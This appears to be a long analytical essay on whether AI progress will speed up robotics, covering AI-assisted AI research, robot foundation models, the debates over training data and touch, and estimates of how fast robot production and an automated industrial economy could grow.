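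One likely reason for the difference, which also matters for robots, is that some tasks are easier to check automatically than others. Developers have improved models at coding and maths through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can check each attempt. Checking a program may take seconds. When a robot is learning to iron a shirt, someone has to build a way of inspecting the shirt, and then crumple it again for the next attempt.

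### AI that does AI research

AI could also speed up robotics by doing robotics research. The clearest evidence comes from AI laboratories, which use their own models to develop the next ones.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas. The company warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

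These figures imply a 50 per cent time horizon of about two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, but in January METR had already measured more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its test tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from this kind of evidence that charts of test results exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

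METR's own investigation of Anthropic points to faster change. In September METR (2026) assessed whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at the company, with ten working days to test its newest model. METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to late October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, also with much uncertainty.

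This was higher than earlier estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that only six weeks before, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document for its newest model. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful. METR also measured progress on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement.

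Even a reliable twofold gain in AI research would not double the pace of robotics. Researchers can test a new language model entirely on a computer, but Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that testing a better way to train robots requires expensive trials in the real world. If thinking and coding took half of a robotics project's time and physical trials took the other half, an AI system that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the project's speed.

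### Time horizons for cars and robots

METR also looked for similar trends outside software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which includes one kind of autonomous robot, the self-driving car. METR took the average distance that Tesla's software drove before a person had to take over and converted it into driving time. It then multiplied that time by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at a constant rate, averaging once every *k* minutes, has a 50 per cent chance of failing within *k* ln 2 minutes.

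The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than in software. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table shows what different doubling times would mean for a robot that now succeeds at one-minute tasks half the time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months (Tesla driving) | 1.5 times | 8 minutes |
| 196 days (software since 2019) | 3.6 times | 10 hours |
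| 131 days (software since 2023) | 7 times | 11 days |
| 89 days (software since 2024) | 17 times | 3 years |

The Tesla figure is a single, rough data point. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data METR would need to measure this. Drivers may also switch on Tesla's software only where they expect it to work well. Still, METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It thought that even in fields where AI was then weak, AI might progress within five years from tasks that take seconds or minutes to tasks that take days or weeks.

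METR also collected scores for RLBench, a set of robot tasks, but its written findings give no doubling time for them. Task length may be a poor measure of difficulty for robots. METR left video comprehension out of its main comparison because long videos were hardly more difficult for models than short ones. Similarly, packing identical blocks for an hour may be easier for a robot than picking up one match.

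### How a robot foundation model works

AI progress could carry over to robots most directly through the models. A robot foundation model takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and readings of the robot's own position. It converts these into lists of numbers and uses them to calculate how the arms and grippers should move next. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras record the result, and the cycle repeats. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that keeps 30 seconds of video in memory and issues movement commands 100 times a second.

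Engineers train most of these models by imitation. They record somebody doing a task, have the model predict the next movement at each step, and adjust it to make the predictions more accurate. In 2023, Google DeepMind set the pattern for many later models with RT-2. Its engineers took a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet and trained it further on robot demonstrations. According to *Robots* (2026), an industry review by the investment firm Activant Capital, RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts at tasks outside its robot training, nearly double its predecessor's rate.

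RT-2 inherited knowledge of what things are and what words mean. A model trained on thousands of captioned photographs of mugs can find one on a cluttered table, even if no robot demonstration included a mug. But a photograph does not show how hard to grip the handle, which is probably why the vision-language model that Physical Intelligence fine-tuned without earlier robot training completed none of Holson's tasks.

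The same weakness appears even on a computer screen. METR cites a study of 550 failed attempts by AI models to operate a desktop computer. More than 75 per cent of the failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the models had written detailed and accurate plans.

Some developers now rely less on what a model has learned from the internet. Generalist AI says it trained GEN-1, its April 2026 model, from scratch on its own recordings of physical activity. If this approach proves best, robotics will still benefit from the methods and computing equipment that chatbot developers use, but improvements in chatbots' knowledge may do little to make robots more dexterous.

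### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots will improve more slowly than chatbots because they lack comparable training data. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect an approach like the one used for chatbots to produce robot surgeons and butlers within a few years.

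*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the data available for training robots with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it all, according to a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had needed nearly a year to collect it. At that rate, matching a vision-language model's data would take about 100,000 years.

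Goldberg does not think it will take that long, but he sees problems with each obvious shortcut. Teleoperation is slow because a person has to control every movement. Simulation is unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

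He therefore recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording what they do. Conventional engineering would make them reliable enough to sell, and the recorded data would then help them learn related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

Three months after Goldberg's editorial appeared, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation, or about 31 years, and said that data no longer limited robotics. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is some 3,200 times as much, so the dataset would have to double about 12 times to match it.

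How long that would take depends on how fast the collection grows. Generalist said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At a constant 10,000, it would need about 1,700 years, but if the dataset doubled every six months, it would need only six years. By April 2026 the dataset had passed half a million hours, nearly double the November figure. A constant rate explains almost all of that increase without exponential growth, since 22 weeks at 10,000 hours each would have brought the total to 490,000.

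Under Goldberg's definition, Generalist's hours of data may not count. In April the company said that it had trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 on data from people wearing inexpensive recording devices, and that this data included no robots. If such recordings train robots almost as well as robot data does, his definition is too narrow and the shortage is less severe than he thought.

The comparison also mixes very different units. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, while a robot that records its position 100 times a second stores 360,000 readings. Most of those readings are almost identical to the one before, so neither number measures how much there is to learn. A chatbot also learns about medieval history and tax law, which a robot doesn't need to clear a table. Any knowledge that robots get from vision-language models narrows the gap further.

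Other factors could make the gap larger. *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS, reports that researchers expect complex physical tasks to require much more data than language did. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume, and 22 years of sorting packages may teach a robot little about handling socks. Goldberg's number shows how scarce robot data is, but nobody can use it to predict when the gap will close.

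### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it would not be enough. Training on large datasets has succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but in each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they could draw on decades of work on telephones that had shown which parts of a sound a listener needs.

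No comparable technology exists for touch. People have never had a reason to record a touch, send it or play it back. Brooks therefore expects little from Figure's and Tesla's plans to train humanoids on video of people's hands, because video records how the fingers move but not what they feel.

He illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

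The experiment shows that touch makes people faster and surer, but not that manipulation is impossible without it, since the woman did light the match. Robots already take three to ten times as long as people at many tasks, so taking four times as long might be acceptable. But she had spent her life learning with normal touch, and she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot that learns only from video has neither advantage. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

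Some researchers do collect touch data. Brooks himself describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels forces at the joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Inference Magazine describes three touch-sensing projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, one of which is developing an electronic skin. Holson was surprised by how well wrist cameras worked, which suggests that robots can also infer some forces from what they see.

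Another reply is that robots don't need human-like hands. In The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG*, Goldberg discusses why simpler grippers often do better. Brooks would partly agree, since he notes that a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Success with grippers is therefore progress for robotics, but it doesn't support companies' promises of a humanoid that can do any manual job.

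Better simulation could supply some of the missing contact data. NVIDIA says it is working with Skild AI on software that models how robots touch and grip solid objects. Both companies have products to sell, and the software would still have to overcome the tiny errors that Goldberg describes.

### What the scaling results show

The most direct challenge to Brooks comes from Generalist's results, although the company ran the tests and reported the results itself. With GEN-0 it claimed to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and the model's errors. If *D* is the amount of data, the error in predicting the next movement is

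*L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>α</sup>*

where *D<sub>c</sub>* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from their results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. If *α* were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling would cut the error by about 7 per cent, and the 12 doublings needed to close Goldberg's gap would cut it by 56 per cent.

A scaling law makes progress more predictable, which supports premise 2, but it does not make progress fast, because each further improvement takes twice as much data as the last. The law also predicts errors in individual movements, and reducing those errors does not translate directly into more completed chores. Model size matters too, since Generalist's models with one billion adjustable parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with seven billion kept improving.

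Generalist tested GEN-1 on complete tasks. It reported an average success rate of 99 per cent on folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the initial training. Each task required only about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. A robot with a 99 per cent success rate would manage that only about once in 70 million tries, so GEN-1 must have been far more reliable than that on this task. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99 per cent and that some jobs would require a higher success rate.

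These tasks call for fairly precise movements, and Brooks's argument gives little reason to expect such high success rates from a model trained mainly on recordings of people. But the tasks are also short and repetitive, and none of them shows the general dexterity that he says humanoids will lack.

### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each claimed that their robots could perform new tasks after a single demonstration. Engineers normally collect many examples of a new task and use them to adjust the model's internal numbers, or weights. The two companies instead give the model one demonstration alongside its camera images, and it copies the task without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A chatbot does something similar when a user shows it a table and asks for another in the same format.

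Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets. With a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average. After brief additional training on five minutes of data for each task, the average rose to 83 per cent. The company says it never trained the model to learn in context and was surprised that it could. In some cases, GEN-1.5 could also learn from a simulated demonstration, although it had never trained on simulated data.

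Skild AI gave its S1 model much longer tasks. *Introducing S1* reports that a robot potted a plant, made pancakes, brewed coffee and assembled a kit, working for up to ten minutes from one video of a person. In the plant task, the robot began moving autonomously 11 minutes after the recording started. On unfamiliar tasks, S1 completed 66 per cent of the steps, compared with 9 per cent for a similar model that received written instructions. Skild estimates that one video was as useful as about 380 training examples, though a model trained on 2,000 examples completed 86 per cent of the steps.

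The 66 per cent includes steps that the robot could attempt only because people had stepped in after earlier failures. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a robot would complete a 24-step task without help about once in 21,000 attempts. Skild has shown videos of whole tasks, so failures presumably cluster in certain tasks, but The Rundown AI notes that Skild's figures do not show how often S1 finishes unaided. Skild also has a strong incentive to impress, having raised nearly $1.7 billion, according to *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026).

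If the claims hold up, they are good evidence that methods carry over from language to robotics. Generalist compares its result with OpenAI's GPT-3, which averaged about 45 per cent on language tasks after one example. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so robots would have reached a similar milestone about six years later. The percentages are not comparable, however, because they come from different tasks. Robots also may not follow the same path at the same speed, because language models had the internet to learn from.

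In-context learning also makes progress depend less on data. Goldberg's calculation assumes that people must collect robot data before a capable robot can exist. A robot that can learn a task from one video still needs extensive initial training, but people no longer have to spend weeks collecting data to teach it another task.

### Brains or bodies

The remaining dispute is whether robots are held back by their "brains", which choose their movements, or by their bodies, which might be unable to do the work even with perfect control.

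Inference Magazine argues that even a superintelligent AI could not make current robots do everything people do, because their bodies are too limited. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 and the Shadow dexterous hand 4. One robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors, compared with roughly 17,000 receptors in a human hand. A superintelligent AI could suggest new materials and sensor layouts, but someone would still have to build them and test, for example, whether a sensor survived a month of heavy use.

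A reader's comment below the article disagrees, arguing that people learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, so a truly superior AI should be able to do the same without years of robotics research. The reader recalls seeing a teleoperated robot clean a messy house, perhaps a decade earlier. If so, the machinery for much household work has existed for years, and only an AI that can control it well enough is missing.

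Teleoperation therefore offers a rough test of a robot's body. If a skilled person can do a chore through the robot, its body is good enough for that chore. If the person struggles, as in the press test of NEO, the body may still be good enough, because remote controls give the operator a poor view and little sense of force. An AI system connected directly to the robot's motors and sensors might do better. Generalist reports that GEN-1 can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from.

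The speed of AI progress probably carries over to some robot tasks more than others. GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0 at folding boxes, from 81 to 99 per cent, came mostly from better training, so the AI model had been the main limit on that task. Heavy lifting and work that depends on sensitive fingertips are more likely to need new hardware.

How suddenly robots could improve depends on whether software or hardware is holding them back. If it is software, a company could send a better model to every compatible robot as an update, and the robots might gain new abilities within days. The number of robots already in use would then matter a great deal. If it is hardware, companies would need new parts and factories before robots could benefit from even a dramatic advance in AI.

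Data shortages fall in between. If robots must collect their own experience, progress will depend on how many robots are working, but a method that learns from far fewer examples could still produce a sudden advance. Another reader of Inference Magazine, who accepts that superintelligent AI might arrive, expects a substantial delay before machines could do without people, because there would be too few robots at first and factories and power plants take years to build.

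## How fast robots could multiply

The length of such a delay depends on manufacturing, so Premise 2 needs support from production figures as well as AI research. Those figures vary enormously between kinds of robot.

### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière, the two Epoch AI researchers who had assessed the 14 tasks, published *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* in April 2026. It estimates how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025, and the doubling time of each kind's output.

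| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids worldwide. Denain and Rivière consider that number very speculative and the trend behind it probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, and those purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots whose work justifies their price.

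The trend is still some evidence that production could grow quickly. Humanoid output has grown faster than output of many other products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to automate their production lines, because demand has not required it.

The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese companies have cut prices to more than 90 per cent below those of the American maker Boston Dynamics, and a basic model now costs about $1,600.

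Robotic arms, the robots that factories rely on most, have the longest record and the slowest growth. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives slightly higher figures than Epoch, reporting that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 per cent, and that the number in operation rose 9 per cent to five million. At 9 per cent a year, that number would double in about eight years. According to the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*, the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies that annual installations will grow by about 7 per cent a year.

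### Counting humanoids in 2026

Humanoid output was still growing quickly in the first half of 2026, though estimates differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide, while its peer Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of another Chinese industry group put the country's shipments above 40,000 in the same week, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

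The groups may disagree partly because they define a shipment differently. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215. But those numbers differ by less than 10 per cent, so the groups probably also disagree about which machines count as humanoids.

The growth rate is less doubtful than the total. Smart Analytics counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If the count rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, it doubled about every six months, which matches Epoch's estimate for earlier years.

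Smart Analytics does not expect this to last. It forecasts 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which means doubling about every 16 months. The firm also found that industrial and commercial customers took more than 70 per cent of shipments, compared with about 50 per cent a year earlier, so demand may be becoming less unusual. But An ninh Thủ đô adds that relatively few of the robots do economically productive work.

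### Factories and reducers

To find the physical limits, Denain and Rivière imagine a demand shock in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and customers want as many as factories can make. They assume that money is plentiful and that human engineers and workers still run production.

The first step is to build new factories. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could probably build one in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more common. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

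Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid plant in the United States, to estimate how much factory space it would take to make ten million humanoids a year. The plant covers 70,000 square feet and makes at most a few hundred robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. If it reached 60 per cent of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The world's carmakers already operate on this scale.

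Most parts would not hold back humanoid production. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for instance, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. Servo motors, torque sensors and some precision screws would run short only once output reached millions of humanoids a year.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, compact gearboxes that trade an electric motor's speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's model humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the hips. Manufacturers make about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, sets the same limit, since manufacturers make two million a year and each robot needs four.

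That ceiling is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the ceiling in two and a half years. The real limit is lower, because the calculation is based on every reducer in the world going into humanoids, and other machines need reducers too.

Better hands would further lower the number of humanoids that existing reducer production can support. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. That would lower the number to about 170,000 humanoids a year. Companies may avoid the problem by selling robots with simple grippers, which are good enough for much warehouse work.

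Reducer makers can also expand. They work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### What wars did to production

Wars are the closest precedent for a demand shock. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output of several products grew before and after governments suddenly wanted far more of them. The last column shows the growth rate after the shock divided by the rate before it.

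| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
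| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The estimate uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases. Output of quadruped robots grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplied by that speed-up, it would grow 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, doubling every five to seven months. Output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

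Robot production could grow faster or slower than the wartime comparison suggests. Robots that can replace most manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than tanks were, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order a carmaker to build tanks, and few governments would order one to build dishwashing robots. Even with such powers, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

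Denain and Rivière then suppose a shock arrives at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. They think the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider a rate of 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The wartime comparison alone had given a higher range, 10 to 30 million, because it left out the delays in building factories and expanding the supply of parts.

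Ten million humanoids a year would be about 600 times the 2025 output. But billions of people do physical work, and at a steady ten million a year it would take a century to build a billion robots. The forecast also depends on a shock that has not happened, and robots that complete a household chore in 56 per cent of trials will not cause one. The forecast supports premise 2 only for someone who already expects robots to become far more useful soon.

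### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots will build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar focus on it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more of both.

They expect this loop to start later than the one in which AI improves AI, and to be slower at first. Robots improve more slowly than AI software. A developer who trains a powerful AI system can also run millions of copies at once, whereas building millions of humanoids would take years.

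In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a phone so that an AI system can watch and listen to the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make the average worker about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management could triple productivity, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

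That estimate is probably too high. Doubling the manual workforce would take one willing office worker for every manual worker, and poor countries have far fewer. The best firms also lead partly because they have newer machinery, which other firms can't get through phone advice. But the first stage requires no progress in robotics, so it could begin while robots were still clumsy.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of mines, factories and vehicles would make everything in the network, including more robots, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast such a network could double, assuming today's machinery and plenty of AI to direct it.

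One way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to calculate how long factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they held, so in principle they could reproduce that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, though building factories from scratch would offset some of the gain.

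The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as skilfully as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But this leaves out the cost of new factories, which would be very expensive to build in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar adjust for that, and for the savings from no longer paying human planners and engineers, and again arrive at a year or less.

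They are less certain than that suggests. Their main text puts the first doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Later doublings would be faster, because manufacturers learn to produce things more cheaply as they produce more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The third stage would be nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

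This last stage is much more speculative than the others. Fruit flies show that a complex object can copy itself in days, but they rely on food made by other organisms and cannot build a power station. Nobody has designed a machine that could both copy itself that quickly and build a power station. Yearly doubling would be fast enough to justify concern about pace, even without such a machine.

### A doubling time from an input-output table

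Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from government statistics. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he estimates how fast the American economy of 2017 could have grown if machines had done all the work. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

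His data come from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. It shows, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses and how much aluminium an aircraft maker uses. The US table covers 402 industries, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

A toy economy with one industry, in which machines make machines, shows how such a table yields a doubling time. Producing $100 worth of machines a year uses up $50 of parts and materials and wears out $10 of equipment, which leaves $40. Production on that scale requires $80 of equipment. If the owners reinvest all $40, their equipment grows by 40/80, or 50 per cent a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

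For many industries the calculation is the same, with lists and tables in place of single numbers. If *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output, then

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

where *Ax* is what the industries use up as parts and materials, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one balance of industries lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. That balance contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the American economy does now. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

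The real economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. They also have little reason to build more factories than their workers can run. Robots would remove that limit because factories can make more of them.

Binder's longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. The table assumes that plants run around the clock, as they might in a war.

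| Assumption added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computers, replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

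The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in about two years, even with plants working their current hours. Most of the capital is in factories, power stations and roads, so expensive robots add only modestly to the total. How much of the output people choose to consume matters much more.

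Binder's result is not fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's. They thank him for suggesting their calculation from factory capital, and he thanks Davidson for comments on his own calculation. His table is much more detailed, but both methods compare the value of equipment with the value it produces, so any error in that approach would affect both.

Yearly doubling would also not begin at once. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from today's economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for rapid growth. Energy output, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder considers the early part of this path broadly comparable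 to Epoch's forecast of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a demand shock. But his model starts with fully automated production already working, so it leaves out the time engineers would need to learn how to automate it.

Robots could multiply faster with different production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if companies stopped building offices, used cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, and revived older methods. In 1947, for example, American industry used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel than it does now. That is a disadvantage when workers are expensive, but it would help an economy that could build robots to do the work. Binder admits that several of these effects are uncertain.

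### From one million robots to one billion

Small differences in doubling time lead to very different numbers of robots over time. A population of *N* robots that doubles every *T* years reaches *M* robots after *T* log₂(*M/N*) years. Going from one million robots to one billion is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from one million to one billion |
|---|---|
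| 6 months (the recent humanoid trend) | 5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 years | 30 years |
| 8 years (the trend in robotic arms) | 80 years |

If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be only 32 million after five years, and half of the billion would appear in the tenth year. A government that waited until robots were common would therefore have little time left to prepare. If the number doubled every three years, growing from half a billion to a billion would take three years instead of one.

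Learning could shorten the process further. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If robots followed the average for the whole economy, Davidson and Hadshar would expect the growth rate to double after every three doublings. The first three doublings would then take a year each, the next three would take six months each, the following three would take three months each, and the tenth would take about six weeks, for a total of about 5.4 years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the total would be 7.5 years.

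None of these periods starts today. They start once robots can build robots without much human work, and that may be decades away.

### Whether machines can do all the work

The loop requires AI that can do all the cognitive work of production. Binder concedes that current systems are not close and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. AI companies may build such AI sooner by using AI to do their research, but he accepts that AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2050. His estimate is of how fast production could grow after AGI arrives, so a skeptic can accept it and still think the explosion is far off.

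It also requires robots that can do nearly all the manual work. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is almost true by definition, because controlling a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. But AI might do all ordinary office work years before it could steer a robot hand through a repair, and until then it couldn't do every remote job. Today's chatbots are much better at office work than at controlling robots.

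Brooks's doubts about robot hands are a more specific objection. Binder replies that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Engineers could also redesign the work, for instance by bolting a drill to a robot's arm instead of giving it fingers to hold one. This reply is good for new factories, where engineers control the layout, but weaker for repairs to the old power stations and pipelines that the first robot factories would depend on.

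Some tasks may resist automation even if most do not. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that these "weak links" will limit the growth explosion, because when production needs many steps, the slowest one holds back the rest. For example, a car plant with unlimited welders cannot sell cars if nobody can install the brakes. Jones and Tonetti base their argument on a study of past automation in the US economy, though they describe their draft as very preliminary.

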